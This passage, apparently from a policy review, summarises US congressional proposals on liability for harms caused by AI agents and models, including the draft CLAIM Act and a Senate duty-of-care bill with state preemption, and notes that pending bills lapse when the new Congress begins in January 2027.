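Other lawmakers have focused on liability. In October, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported on Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. A bipartisan group of senators wants both civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would create a federal duty of care but override state AI laws. If the override reached ordinary negligence claims, injured people could lose more from it than they gained from the new duty.

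All these drafts and bills have until 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins. Any bill that Congress has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.
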